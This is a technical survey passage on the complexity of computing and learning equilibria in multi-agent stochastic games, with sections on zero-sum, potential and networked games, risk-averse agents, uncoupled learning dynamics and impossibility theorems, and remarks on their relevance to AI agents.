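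One way to find a normal-form correlated equilibrium is to treat each complete strategy as a single action and keep swap regret low over all of them. With $N$ actions and a tolerance of $\varepsilon$, older methods needed on the order of $N/\varepsilon^2$ rounds, which is infeasible when $N$ counts strategies. In 2024, Dagan and colleagues, and separately Peng and Rubinstein, published methods that need only $(\log N)^{O(1/\varepsilon)}$ rounds. For $N=2^{1000}$ and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about $10^{28}$ rounds if the constant in the exponent is 1, compared with more than $10^{300}$ before. At a tolerance of 0.01, it is about $10^{284}$, and most of the advantage is lost. Dagan and colleagues also proved that any such learner needs a number of rounds either nearly proportional to $N$ or exponential in some power of $1/\varepsilon$.

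For stochastic games with a fixed number of agents and a finite number of steps, Anagnostides and colleagues do much better by computing the plan centrally. They use backward induction, but at each state they look for a correlated equilibrium in which obeying is worth the same to an agent whichever recommendation it receives. One such equilibrium in the concert game has three equally likely outcomes: both choose Bach, both choose Stravinsky, or agent 1 chooses Bach and agent 2 Stravinsky. Obeying is then worth 1 to each agent under either recommendation, so agent 1 prefers to stop and get 1.25, even if it reads its recommendation in advance.

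To find such an equilibrium, the algorithm tries every combination of the agents' payoffs on a fine grid and solves a linear program for each. It then draws the recommendations independently at different states, so an agent's recommendation in one state carries no information about what the others will do in other states. With $n$ agents, the running time is $S(AH/\varepsilon)^{O(n)}$, which is polynomial in $1/\varepsilon$ for fixed $n$ but grows quickly with $n$. A grid with 101 values per agent has about 10,000 combinations for two agents and about $10^{20}$ for ten. The algorithm also needs a full description of the game, so it is not a method for independent learners.

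Anagnostides and colleagues prove that the dependence on the number of agents is hard to avoid if the recommendations at different states are independent. Finding a plan with independent recommendations is PPAD-hard for many agents with two actions each, even if the game has only two steps and the tolerance shrinks no faster than one over the number of agents. It is also PPAD-hard for three agents if the tolerance is exponentially small. It is not known whether plans that correlate recommendations across states could avoid this hardness.

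## Agents with opposed or shared interests

The hardness results so far concern agents whose interests partly clash and partly agree. If two agents' interests are exactly opposed, or if all the agents share a goal, equilibria are much easier to compute and simple learning rules can reach them. A designer who sets the agents' rewards can sometimes create these conditions, so it matters how closely the rewards must meet them.

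### Two agents with opposed interests

Shapley's procedure for two-agent zero-sum games, also called value iteration, converges because it is a contraction. If two sets of guesses about future payoffs differ by at most 1 in every state, the one-round games built from them differ by at most $\gamma$ in every entry. A strategy that guarantees agent 1 some amount in one of these games guarantees it at least that amount minus $\gamma$ in the other, so the values of the two games differ by at most $\gamma$.

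The argument relies on the fact that all equilibria of a one-round zero-sum game give the same payoffs, which is not true of general games. An equilibrium strategy also guarantees its user at least the value of the game against any opponent, even one that never learns.

Value iteration is slow when agents are patient. Reducing the error a hundredfold takes 44 iterations with a discount factor of $\gamma=0.9$, about 46,000 with $\gamma=0.9999$, and more than $10^{30}$ with $\gamma=1-10^{-30}$, even though that discount factor can be written with only thirty digits. For turn-based games, Hansen, Miltersen and Zwick (2010), in *Strategy iteration is strongly polynomial for 2-player turn-based stochastic games*, found a bound that is polynomial for any fixed discount factor but also grows with $1/(1-\gamma)$.

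*A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (Soleymani and Farina, 2026) gives an algorithm that largely avoids this problem, even for simultaneous moves. The algorithm keeps a range of possible values for each state, all equally wide. Each round cuts an eighth off one end of every range, so 35 rounds narrow the ranges a hundredfold whatever the discount factor $\gamma$. The hard part is deciding which end is safe to cut. To do this, the algorithm fixes the values of half the states, solves the smaller problem for the rest, and combines many such rough answers by majority vote. The total time is quasipolynomial and depends on $\gamma$ only through the logarithm of $1/(1-\gamma)$.

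Suppose the agents' interests are nearly opposed, so that their two payoffs at each step sum to between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A designer can replace agent 1's payoff with half the difference between the two payoffs (agent 1's minus agent 2's), and agent 2's payoff with the negative of that. This changes each payoff by at most $\delta/2$ per step, so an equilibrium of the adjusted game is an approximate equilibrium of the real one, with a tolerance of $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With $\delta=0.01$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the tolerance is 0.1. Finding an equilibrium with a much smaller tolerance can be hard again, because any two-agent game meets the condition once its payoffs are scaled down enough.

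### Average payoffs over an endless game

Without discounting, zero-sum games are easiest to analyse when agents take turns. A simple stochastic game is a two-player version of the token games described earlier, in which one player wants the token to reach a target and the other wants to prevent this. Both players have optimal strategies that always choose the same move at a given vertex.

The answer to the question "can the first player win with probability at least 1/2?" therefore has a short proof, whether it is yes or no. The proof is the first player's strategy if the answer is yes and the opponent's if it is no, since linear programming can quickly find the other player's best reply to either strategy. This puts the problem in both NP and coNP, the class of questions whose "no" answers have short proofs. It is therefore unlikely to be NP-complete, but for decades nobody found a polynomial-time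 algorithm.

In a mean-payoff game, every move has a numerical weight, and the players care about the average weight per move in the long run. Without chance vertices, two fixed strategies lead to a cycle that repeats forever, and the average weight of that cycle determines the outcome. In *Strategy recovery for Mean-Payoff Games is as hard as solving them*, Dorfman and Zwick (2026) still described the existence of a polynomial-time algorithm as a major open problem, even for these games without chance.

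OpenAI published deterministic quasipolynomial algorithms for games without chance in September 2026 and for games with chance in October. *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games* (Lu, Xiao and Fang, 2026) then gave an algorithm that takes $N^{O(2^k)}$ operations, where $N$ measures the size of the graph and $k$ is the number of chance vertices. This is polynomial for any fixed $k$, including zero.

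Their algorithm removes the chance vertices one at a time. It replaces a chance vertex with an exit of unknown value $x$ and solves the remaining game in terms of $x$. Whenever the next step depends on whether $x$ is above or below some number, the algorithm tries that number as the exit's value and calculates the chance vertex's resulting value. If the result is higher than the number, so is the true $x$. Each removal can roughly square the running time, so the method is practical only with very few chance vertices. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) lists a polynomial-time algorithm for turn-based stochastic zero-sum games among the latest advances and doesn't mention any limit on chance vertices.

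Dorfman and Zwick prove that, in mean-payoff games without chance, finding optimal strategies is as hard as solving the game from scratch, even when the value of every position is known. Knowing one player's optimal strategy does not help either, because a best reply to it may be a poor strategy in general.

They illustrate this with two positions. At *a*, the first player, who wants low costs, can stay at no cost or move to *b*. At *b*, the second player, who wants high costs, can stay at no cost or move back to *a*. A round trip has a negative average cost. If the first player always stays at *a*, the second player does equally well by staying at *b* or moving back. But if the first player always leaves *a*, moving back leads to endless round trips, which are worse for the second player than staying at *b*. Similarly, an AI agent trained against a single optimal opponent may still be exploitable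 by other opponents.

Simultaneous moves make these games harder. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (Asadi and Chatterjee, 2026) proves that an approximate value always has a short proof that is quick to check, although near-optimal strategies may need infinite memory. In games about reaching a target, near-optimal strategies need only the current state, but their probabilities can be doubly exponentially small. Deciding whether the exact value reaches a given threshold is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications gives a positive number. The sign is difficult to determine because repeated squaring can produce a number with $2^{100}$ digits in about a hundred steps.

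### Learning rules that circle the equilibrium

Learning agents can fail to reach an equilibrium even in a very simple zero-sum game. In matching pennies, two agents each choose heads or tails. Agent 1 wins if the choices match, and agent 2 wins if they differ. If the stake is 1/4 and agents 1 and 2 choose heads with probabilities $1/2+x$ and $1/2+y$, agent 1's expected payoff is $xy$ and agent 2's is $-xy$. The only equilibrium is $x=y=0$.

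If each agent moves its probability in the direction that raises its own payoff, with step size $\eta$, then $x$ becomes $x+\eta y$ and $y$ becomes $y-\eta x$. The squared distance from equilibrium changes to

$$(x+\eta y)^2+(y-\eta x)^2=(1+\eta^2)(x^2+y^2).$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the squared distance from the equilibrium grows by 1% per step. The agents circle the equilibrium about once every 63 steps, and after 500 steps they are twelve times as far from it as at the start, provided neither probability has reached 0 or 1. Smaller steps slow the drift but do not reverse it.

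The trouble is that each agent reacts to where the other was, while the other is already moving on. An optimistic rule corrects for this by assuming that the latest change in the gradient will continue:

$$x_{t+1}=x_t+2\eta y_t-\eta y_{t-1},\qquad y_{t+1}=y_t-2\eta x_t+\eta x_{t-1}.$$

With the same step size, the agents now spiral inwards, and after 500 steps they are at about 8% of their original distance.

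Another correction is to look ahead. Each agent works out where a trial step of size $\xi$ would take both of them, then takes its real step, of size $\eta$, from its old position using the gradient at the trial position. Near the equilibrium of matching pennies, this multiplies the squared distance by $(1-\eta\xi)^2+\eta^2$. With $\eta=\xi=0.1$, the factor is 0.990, but with a larger trial step of $\xi=1$ it is 0.82, and the distance shrinks tenfold about every 23 steps. *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics* (Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues, 2026) studies a rule of this kind, which combines large trial steps with small real ones. It proves that the error shrinks by a constant factor per step in one-round zero-sum games with a unique equilibrium, though the factor depends on the game and can be close to 1. It also shows that the rule lacks the no-regret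 property, so the rule offers less protection against an opponent that follows a different one.

For optimistic gradient steps, the best guarantee that Fasoulakis and colleagues cite for all one-round zero-sum games is an error of order $1/\sqrt t$ after $t$ steps. In *From Average-Iterate to Last-Iterate Convergence in Games* (2025), Cai, Luo and colleagues improve this to about $1/t$ by having each agent play the running average of the strategies its no-regret rule recommends, since these averages converge quickly under good rules. From two successive averages, the agent can work out how its actions would have done against the strategy the other agent's rule last recommended, which is the feedback its own rule needs.

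These rates require each agent to see what each of its actions would have earned on average, but agents often see only the payoff of the action they took. *The Harder Path* (Fiegel and colleagues, 2025) proves that when such agents don't communicate, no rule can guarantee that the error of the strategies actually played falls faster than $t^{-1/4}$. It also gives rules that nearly match this limit. At this rate, halving the error takes 16 times as many rounds, compared with four times for strategies averaged over the rounds. For stochastic games in which play keeps returning to every state, a 2023 method by Cai and colleagues guarantees a rate of roughly $t^{-1/9}$, so halving the error can take about 500 times as many rounds.

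A company that trains two agents against each other, such as an attacker and a monitor, can make the game exactly zero-sum by setting one agent's reward to the negative of the other's. Outside training, opposition is rarely exact, because a real attacker spends resources on its attempts and an outage may hurt both sides. In a one-round game whose payoffs add up to within $\delta$ of zero, the average strategies of no-regret learners still form an approximate equilibrium under the real payoffs, with a tolerance of $2\delta$ plus the learners' regrets.

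### Agents that share a goal

A Markov potential game is a stochastic game in which a single function $\Phi$ tracks every agent's incentives. If agent $i$ changes its strategy from $x_i$ to $x_i'$ while the others keep theirs, $x_{-i}$, then from every starting state

$$V_i(x_i',x_{-i})-V_i(x_i,x_{-i})=\Phi(x_i',x_{-i})-\Phi(x_i,x_{-i}).$$

The simplest case is a team whose members all receive the same payoff, which then serves as $\Phi$.

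Leonardos, Overman and colleagues proved in *Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (2021) that independent learners reach approximate equilibria in these games. Each agent adjusts its stationary strategy in the direction that raises its own value. A change in one agent's strategy changes $\Phi$ by the same amount as that agent's value, so the agents together climb $\Phi$ even if none of them knows it exists. With small enough steps, whenever some agent could still gain more than $\varepsilon$, the next step raises $\Phi$ by at least an amount proportional to $\varepsilon^2$. This can happen only about $1/\varepsilon^2$ times because $\Phi$ is bounded. The proof assumes that every state can occur as a starting state, so that no agent can neglect any state.

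The resource game as a whole has no potential, even though its one-round payoffs at G do. Suppose agent 1 always grabs and agent 2 restrains itself half the time. Agent 2 switches to permanent restraint, which changes its own value by −0.50. Agent 1 then switches to restraint half the time, which changes its own value by +0.64. Agent 2 returns to its original strategy (+0.70), and then agent 1 does too (+0.39). A potential would change by the same amount as the switching agent's value at each step, so these changes would have to add up to zero, but they add up to 1.23. The potential does not exist because the agents' actions also determine how long the game lasts. If the actions did not affect the next state, potentials for the separate states would combine into one for the whole game.

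Small violations do little harm if the agents ignore small gains. If an agent's gain and the change in $\Phi$ differ by at most $\delta$, any change of strategy that gains the agent more than $2\delta$ raises $\Phi$ by more than $\delta$. Agents that take turns and make only such changes must eventually stop at an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of $2\delta$.

A designer who controls the rewards can create a potential by giving every agent the team's total reward. In the resource game, restraint is then better than grabbing no matter what the other agent does, so the learners that earlier ended up in mutual grabbing now learn restraint. Against a partner that grabs half the time, for example, restraint is worth 4.55 and grabbing 2.5. Partial sharing may also help, since mutual grabbing is no longer an equilibrium if each agent weights the other's payoff more than half as much as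 its own.

But learners with identical rewards can still settle on a poor equilibrium, as in the earlier game with three equilibria, and large teams can do worse than small ones. Suppose every member of a team of $n$ agents gets 10 if all choose X, and otherwise the fraction of agents that chose Y. Everyone choosing X is an equilibrium worth 10, and everyone choosing Y is one worth 1. If each of the others chooses X with probability $p$, switching from Y to X gains an agent

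$$10p^{n-1}-\frac1n.$$

At $p=1/2$ this is positive for up to seven agents, so agents that start by trying each action half the time learn X. With eight or more it is negative, and they learn Y. Each agent still correctly moves in the direction that increases the potential, but they end at a local maximum lower than the one at X.

One company's warehouse robots or coding agents can plausibly share a reward, although each agent then finds it harder to tell how much its own actions contributed. Competing companies' agents usually can't share a reward, but some of their interactions still have a potential function. An example is choosing among routes when each route's delay depends only on how many agents use it, provided current choices don't affect later road conditions.

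### Many agents in a network of contests

The zero-sum condition alone doesn't help with three agents, because any two-agent game becomes zero-sum if we add a third agent that has no choices and whose payoff cancels the sum of the other two. The condition does help when interactions are pairwise, as in a zero-sum network. This is a polymatrix game, made up of two-agent games between neighbours, in which all the agents' payoffs add up to zero. The individual two-agent games need not be zero-sum.

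In one-round games of this kind, equilibrium collapse has a short proof. If an agent rejects a CCE and plays a fixed action, its payoff depends only on how often each neighbour chooses each action, not on how the neighbours' choices are correlated. So each agent's payoff under the CCE is at least its best payoff against neighbours that randomise independently with the same probabilities. The CCE payoffs add up to zero, so these best payoffs add up to at most zero. When all the agents randomise independently, their payoffs also add up to zero, and no agent can get more than its best payoff. Every agent must therefore get exactly its best payoff, so the independent strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

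In a stochastic game, transitions between states must not reintroduce three-way interactions. *Last-Iterate Convergence of Policy Dynamics in Zero-Sum Networked Separable Markov Games* (Ma, 2026) uses a condition from earlier work by Park and colleagues. At each step, only one agent's action influences the next state. That agent is chosen at random, with probabilities that depend only on the current state, and every agent that can be chosen must be a neighbour of all the others. Alternatively, no agent's action influences the next state.

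If the game also has a fixed last step, backward induction works, because the payoffs at every step again form a zero-sum network. Ma gives a learning rule that combines optimistic steps with a small bonus for randomising. For $N$ agents with $A$ actions each and $H$ steps, the strategies it produces at the end are an approximate equilibrium after about

$$\frac{N^2H^3\log A}{\varepsilon}$$

iterations, ignoring constants and other logarithms. For ten agents with ten actions, 20 steps and a tolerance of 0.1, this is about 18 million. All the agents must know the payoffs and transitions in full and reveal their strategies to one another after every iteration. These are realistic requirements for software that one company trains, but not for rival traders.

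When the game has no last step, finding a stationary equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This hardness carries over from two-agent games in which agents take turns. Only the moving agent's action matters at each step of such a game, so adding a third agent whose payoff offsets the other two agents' total turns it into a zero-sum network game that meets the condition on transitions. Any stationary equilibrium of the network game then gives one for the original two agents.

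In one-round games, the collapse still holds approximately when there are small three-way effects. If these effects change each of the $N$ agents' payoffs by at most $\kappa$, the separate parts of any CCE form an approximate equilibrium with a tolerance of $2\kappa(N+1)$, which is 0.022 for ten agents and $\kappa=0.001$. Such errors can accumulate in a game with many steps.

Trading agents that only pass money among themselves in pairwise deals nearly meet the condition that payoffs are pairwise and sum to zero, as long as their trades don't move the market. Trading fees break the zero sum, but counting the exchange as another agent with no choices restores it, provided each trader's fee depends only on its own order. If two traders selling together bankrupt a third, that is a three-way effect, which a designer could not easily remove.

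### Agents that distrust their own forecasts

Mazumdar, Panaganti and Shi (2024), in *Tractable Equilibrium Computation in Markov Games through Risk Aversion*, change how the agents choose rather than restricting payoffs. Each agent distrusts its forecast of the others and randomises more than a perfect optimiser would. With enough of both, no-regret learning finds an equilibrium in every one-round game and every stochastic game that ends after a fixed number of steps. This is an equilibrium for agents that choose in this way, but not necessarily for ordinary ones.

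Suppose agent 2 plays the mixed strategy $y$. In a simple two-agent version, agent 1 chooses the mixed strategy $x$ that maximises

$$\min_p\left[u_1(x,p)+\frac{1}{2\tau}\lVert p-y\rVert^2\right]-\frac{\kappa}{2}\lVert x\rVert^2.$$

Here $p$ is a pessimistic forecast of agent 2's strategy, and the squared distance limits how far it moves from $y$. A larger $\tau$ means more distrust. The last term rewards randomising, and a larger $\kappa$ means less precise optimisation. If relative entropy, another measure of the difference between two strategies, replaced the squared distance, the pessimistic value would be the entropic risk measure.

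This makes learning easier because agent 1 in effect plays a zero-sum game against an imaginary opponent that picks $p$. The real agent 2 affects this game only through the penalty. If both agents use the same $\tau$ and $\kappa$, learning works whenever $\kappa\tau\ge 1/4$, regardless of how large the payoffs are or how they conflict. When $\kappa\tau>1/4$, the equilibrium is also unique. If $\kappa\tau$ falls slightly short of 1/4, raising $\kappa$ a little restores the guarantee but introduces a similarly small error in the agents' choices.

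The equilibrium the agents reach depends on how they meet the condition. Suppose the two agents in the resource game decide at the start either to restrain forever or to grab at once. As before, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each and mutual grabbing is worth 1. With $\tau=0.08$ and $\kappa=3.2$, the only equilibrium is mutual restraint. Each agent acts as if its partner will grab with probability 0.4, but restraint still looks better. Mutual grabbing is not an equilibrium because agents this imprecise would restrain about a third of the time even against a partner that always grabbed.

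With $\tau=1$ and $\kappa=0.3$, the condition also holds, but mutual grabbing is the only equilibrium. The agents now distrust each other so much that each prepares for a grab even if its partner is certain to show restraint.

A designer can train its own agents to have these attitudes, and bonuses for randomising are already common in reinforcement learning. In deployment, the result depends on the other agents having them too. An agent that maximises its ordinary expected payoff may gain by deviating, and further training on ordinary payoffs could remove the attitudes that made the equilibrium easy to find.

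## Looking for a learning rule that always converges

Simple learning rules can reach an equilibrium when agents have opposed or shared interests. When critics object that equilibria are hard to compute in general games, economists often reply that the players will eventually reach one. As Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras point out in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, this reply shifts the debate from computation to learning. It works only if some rule for adjusting strategies leads to an equilibrium in every game and from every starting point. Researchers have proposed dozens of rules since 1949, but nobody has found one that takes little computation and always converges.

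Most of this research concerns one-round games that the same agents play repeatedly. These games are a special case of stochastic games, so a rule that worked for all stochastic games would also work for them.

### Agents that ignore each other's payoffs

In *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, Hart and Mas-Colell (2003) call a learning rule uncoupled if each agent's adjustments depend only on its own payoffs and on the strategies everyone is currently playing. The gradient steps in matching pennies are an example. They prove that no uncoupled rule converges in every game, or even in every game with exactly one equilibrium.

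The theorem covers smooth rules in continuous time without randomness or memory. It also requires small displacements from the equilibrium to die out exponentially. The agents don't have to be rational, or even try to raise their payoffs.

One proof uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three agents sit in a circle, and each has two actions and wants to differ from the next agent. Agent $i$ gets $a_i$ if it plays its first action and the next agent plays its second, 1 if it plays its second and the next agent plays its first, and 0 if they match. The numbers $a_1$, $a_2$ and $a_3$ are all close to 1.

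In the only equilibrium, all three agents randomise. Agent 3 will do so only if agent 1 plays its first action with probability $a_3/(1+a_3)$, so agent 1's equilibrium strategy depends on agent 3's payoffs and not on its own. If all three numbers are 1, agent 1 should play its first action with probability 0.5. If only $a_3$ changes, rising to 1.1, that probability should rise to about 0.524.

An uncoupled rule has to treat agent 1 identically in both games. When the other two agents are at 0.5, agent 1 must therefore stay put at 0.5, at 0.524 and at every probability in between, because each is the equilibrium of some game that looks the same to it. So agent 1 never corrects its own displacement. A similar argument shows that it can't react to agent 3's displacement either. If $y_i$ is agent $i$'s distance from 0.5, then close to the equilibrium the rule must have the form

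$$\dot y_1=c\,y_2,\qquad \dot y_2=d\,y_3,\qquad \dot y_3=e\,y_1.$$

The growth rates $\lambda$ of a displacement satisfy $\lambda^3=cde$. If $cde$ is 0, all three rates are 0, so displacements do not die out exponentially. Otherwise, the three rates are evenly spaced around zero in the complex plane, so at least one has a positive real part, and some displacements grow. For example, with $c=d=e=-1$, each agent moves away from the next agent's current leaning. From almost any start near the equilibrium, the agents spiral outwards, and their distance from it grows about 38-fold on each circuit until they are far away.

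Hart and Mas-Colell conclude that the obstacle is missing information. This explains why uncoupled rules can work in zero-sum games, where an agent's own payoffs reveal the opponent's. Uncoupled rules can also reach correlated equilibria in every game. They half-seriously propose a "Coordination Conservation Law", under which coordination must be present either in the equilibrium concept or in the learning rule.

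### Random search with a short memory

The theorem does not apply to rules that use randomness and memory. *Stochastic uncoupled dynamics and Nash equilibrium* (Hart and Mas-Colell, 2006) gives a simple rule for games that have an equilibrium in which nobody randomises. Each agent remembers the last two rounds. If nobody changed action between those rounds, and the agent's own action is a best reply to the others', it plays that action again. Otherwise it picks an action at random.

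Once the agents happen to play an equilibrium twice in a row, none of them ever changes its action again. This eventually happens with probability 1, but it can take a long time. Ten agents with two actions each have 1,024 joint actions. If only one of these is an equilibrium, the agents need about a million rounds to play it twice in a row. Under the same conditions, thirty agents need about $10^{18}$ rounds.

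Remembering only one round is not enough to guarantee convergence. With so little memory, an agent that is making a best reply must repeat its action, because the others might be making best replies too, and changing would break an equilibrium. In one of the paper's examples, two agents have three actions each, and in any outcome other than the equilibrium, only one of them is free to change its action. Reaching the equilibrium would require the other to change, so they never reach it.

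If equilibrium requires the agents to randomise, they can search for blocks of play instead. They act at random until a block of, say, 20 rounds repeats exactly. Each agent then treats the action frequencies in the block as mixed strategies and checks whether its own is nearly a best reply to the others. If every agent's strategy passes, they play those strategies from then on. Otherwise they resume the search. For two agents with two actions each, the chance that a given block of 20 rounds repeats is about one in a trillion.

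Hart and Mas-Colell describe such methods as exhaustive experimentation and doubt that more sensible behaviour would work. In Jordan's game, even banning each agent from playing its currently worst action would force it to play its best reply, which doesn't lead to convergence. Other search rules, including regret testing and learning by trial and error, work even if agents can't see each other's actions, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) note in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*.

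A less wasteful approach gives each agent extra internal variables, such as a forecast of what the others will do. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium* (2023) shows that, for any mixed equilibrium, some gradient rule of this kind can stabilise it, but that every such rule fails in some game where agents want to choose different actions from one another. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) extends the positive result to other types of rules and to games where each agent follows a different rule. A designer who knows the game may therefore find a rule that works for it, at least from starting points near the equilibrium.

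### The cost of not knowing the others' payoffs

Uncoupled agents can learn about each other's payoffs only by watching each other's moves, and an agent with two actions conveys at most one bit per round. *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (Hart and Mansour, 2007) uses this limit to prove that reaching a Nash equilibrium can take a number of rounds exponential in the number of agents.

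In one construction, $n$ agents form two teams, each with a private list of joint actions. Everyone on a team gets a payoff of 2 if the joint action is on the team's list. Otherwise, two members play matching pennies against each other, so one of them can always gain by switching. A joint action is therefore a pure Nash equilibrium exactly when it is on both lists.

In the worst case, checking whether two lists share an entry takes one bit for each possible entry, or $2^n$ bits here. The agents exchange at most $n$ bits per round, so they need at least $2^n/n$ rounds, which is about 36 million for 30 agents. The number of rounds is still exponential if each agent has four actions and every sequence of individual improvements ends at an equilibrium.

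Hart and Mansour left open whether approximate Nash equilibria are easier to reach. *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* (2016) shows that they also take exponentially many rounds, because of the bound on communication described earlier. Correlated equilibria, by contrast, need communication that grows only polynomially with the number of agents. To reach one, the agents all run the same algorithm, which proposes a series of strategy profiles, and each agent announces its expected payoff under each profile.

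*Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria* (2018) reports that no known plausible learning rule converges even to an approximate equilibrium in every game. One of its conditions for plausibility is that the rule converges faster than exhaustive search.

### A game whose equilibria form a loop

Giving the agents full knowledge of the game solves the information problem, but another obstacle can remain. *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2022) proves an impossibility theorem that covers every continuous rule without randomness or memory, including rules that use everyone's payoffs. The proof uses a two-agent game from Kohlberg and Mertens (1986). Each cell lists agent 1's payoff and then agent 2's.

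| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays A** | 1, 1 | 0, −1 | −1, 1 |
| **Agent 1 plays B** | −1, 0 | 0, 0 | −1, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays C** | 1, −1 | 0, −1 | −2, −2 |

A is always a best reply. B is a best reply only to an agent that never plays A, and C is a best reply only to an agent that never plays C. Six pairs of actions are therefore equilibria: AA, AC, BC, BB, CB and CA. Only one agent's action changes from each pair to the next, and from the last pair back to the first. Any mixture of two neighbouring pairs is also an equilibrium, and there are no others, so the equilibria form a closed loop with six sides.

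The theorem uses a strict definition of convergence, which requires the recurrent points to be exactly the equilibria. A point is recurrent if play starting there can return to it with the help of arbitrarily small nudges along the way.

Suppose a rule satisfies this definition. After enough time, it carries every starting point into a thin tube around the loop. The space of strategy pairs is four-dimensional and has no holes, so a film can span the loop, like soap film on a wire ring. As the rule moves the film, the film's edge stays on the loop and still goes round once, but the rest must end up inside the tube. A film with that edge can't fit into the tube without tearing, and a continuous rule can't tear it. Some starting points must therefore stay away from the loop forever.

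Milionis and colleagues make this argument precise with the Conley index, an algebraic description of the pieces and holes of the sets where play can remain. If every starting point approached the loop, the loop and the whole space would have the same index, but only the loop's index indicates a hole.

The result also holds for approximate equilibria. With payoffs scaled between 0 and 1, the set of approximate equilibria is a thickened loop that keeps its hole up to a tolerance of at least 0.09. For smaller tolerances, the hole remains after small changes to all 18 payoffs, so the theorem applies to a range of games. But this version requires play to recur at every approximate equilibrium and nowhere else, whereas a designer would usually be satisfied if the agents always reached one of them.

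### Rules that do converge

*On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria*, published in 2026, shows how much the theorem depends on this strict definition and on the choice of game. In a non-degenerate two-agent game, a strategy that uses $k$ actions never has more than $k$ best replies. Almost all games are non-degenerate, but the loop game is degenerate because a strategy that uses only one action, A, has two best replies, A and C.

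The simplest definition of convergence requires that play approach some equilibrium from every starting point. A stricter one adds a progress measure (a Lyapunov function), a number that falls continually until the agents reach an equilibrium. The definition in the impossibility theorem also requires every equilibrium to be a resting point, and the progress measure to have the same value at all equilibria connected to each other.

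Without this last requirement, convergence is possible even in the loop game. A "Type 1" rule picks one equilibrium, such as AA, and moves the agents straight towards it from any point. The distance to AA is a progress measure, but it differs from one point of the loop to another. Slowing the rule down can make it stop at every equilibrium, but play can still recur elsewhere. A small nudge at BB can send the agents across to AA, and further nudges can take them back along the loop to BB.

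A Type 1 rule exists for every game, but it isn't much like learning. In the version of the resource game where the agents choose only once, at the start, grabbing gives an agent a higher payoff only if the other agent grabs with probability above 7/8. If two agents each grab with probability 0.95, a Type 1 rule aimed at mutual restraint makes them grab less often, even though each would get a higher payoff by grabbing.

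"Type 2" rules can lead to different equilibria from different starting points. A non-degenerate game has an odd number of equilibria. The rule orders them along some direction and cuts the strategy space at every second one, which leaves one equilibrium inside each region. Agents on a cut move towards the equilibrium on it. Agents between cuts move towards the equilibrium in their region, but their direction changes gradually near a cut to keep the rule continuous.

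In the resource example, both agents grab with the same probability at each equilibrium, which is 0, 7/8 or 1. The cut passes through the middle equilibrium and contains all pairs of grabbing probabilities that add up to 1.75. Agents that start on the cut approach the middle equilibrium. Agents that start with a smaller sum end in mutual restraint, and agents that start with a larger sum end in mutual grabbing.

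### Why a single step is hard to compute

Both types of rule are easy to describe if the equilibria are known, but without them even one step is hard to compute. Biggar and his co-authors prove this with an algorithm that searches for equilibria along a line, where a number $t$ gives the position. At an equilibrium, switching to another action must not raise an agent's payoff, and the condition for each action becomes a quadratic inequality in $t$. Sorting the roots of the quadratics shows which values of $t$, if any, give equilibria. For a two-agent game, this search takes polynomial time.

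One step of a Type 1 rule points straight at an equilibrium. If that step were quick to compute in every game, a line search in that direction would find the equilibrium quickly too. Since finding an equilibrium is PPAD-complete, P would equal PPAD.

A quick Type 2 rule would instead imply that NP equals RP, the class of problems that randomised algorithms can solve in polynomial time with errors in only one direction. If a game has only one equilibrium, there are no cuts, and every step points straight at it. If it has several, the gradual change of direction makes a step from a random starting point miss them all with probability 1. An algorithm could therefore solve the NP-hard problem of deciding whether a game has more than one equilibrium by picking a random point, computing one step and searching along its line.

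### The conjecture for all rules

Biggar and his co-authors suspect that the same obstacle affects every rule. As mentioned earlier, they conjecture that P would equal PPAD if some rule took polynomial time per step and converged in every game, however slowly.

The paper proves a weaker result for rules that come with a progress measure that is also quick to compute. Such a rule would turn the search for an equilibrium into a search by successive improvements, where each strategy profile leads to one with a better score and a profile that can't improve is an equilibrium. Every problem in PPAD would then belong to PLS, which complexity theorists consider unlikely. (The paper writes this as PPAD = CLS, where CLS is the overlap of the two classes.) The proof assumes that the rule reaches an exact equilibrium after finitely many steps.

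A proof of the full conjecture may need new methods. The proofs so far treat the rule as a black box, using only its steps at certain points. Biggar and colleagues model such proofs as a contest between a prover and an adversary who claims to have a convergent rule. The prover may ask for the rule's step at polynomially many points and must then name an approximate equilibrium, but the adversary can always win if P differs from PPAD.

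The adversary answers with tiny steps of a standard rule in which agents shift probability to actions that earn more than their current average. The prover could have computed these steps alone, so the answers don't help. The adversary must also show that some convergent rule agrees with its answers. To do this, it uses a rule that follows the answers inside a tiny ball around each point the prover asked about and jumps to a fixed equilibrium everywhere else. If the steps have length $10^{-30}$, the balls have a radius of about $10^{-60}$.

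This rule could fail only if play went from ball to ball forever. But then the fixed equilibrium would have to lie almost exactly on a line through two points the prover already knew, and the line search would have found an approximate equilibrium. A proof of the conjecture will therefore probably have to examine how a rule computes its steps.

### Choosing a rule for AI agents

The known learning rules that converge in every game either search at random for a very long time or need to know an equilibrium in advance, so none gives a company a practical way to guarantee that its agents will converge. Rules that need less computation can still converge in the games that matter to the company, including some where the agents have opposed or shared interests.

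Even random search can be practical if the game is small. If three agents have four actions each, and only one of their 64 joint actions is an equilibrium, the two-round rule finds it in about 4,000 rounds. With ten such agents it needs about $10^{12}$ rounds, which would take 35 years at a thousand rounds a second.

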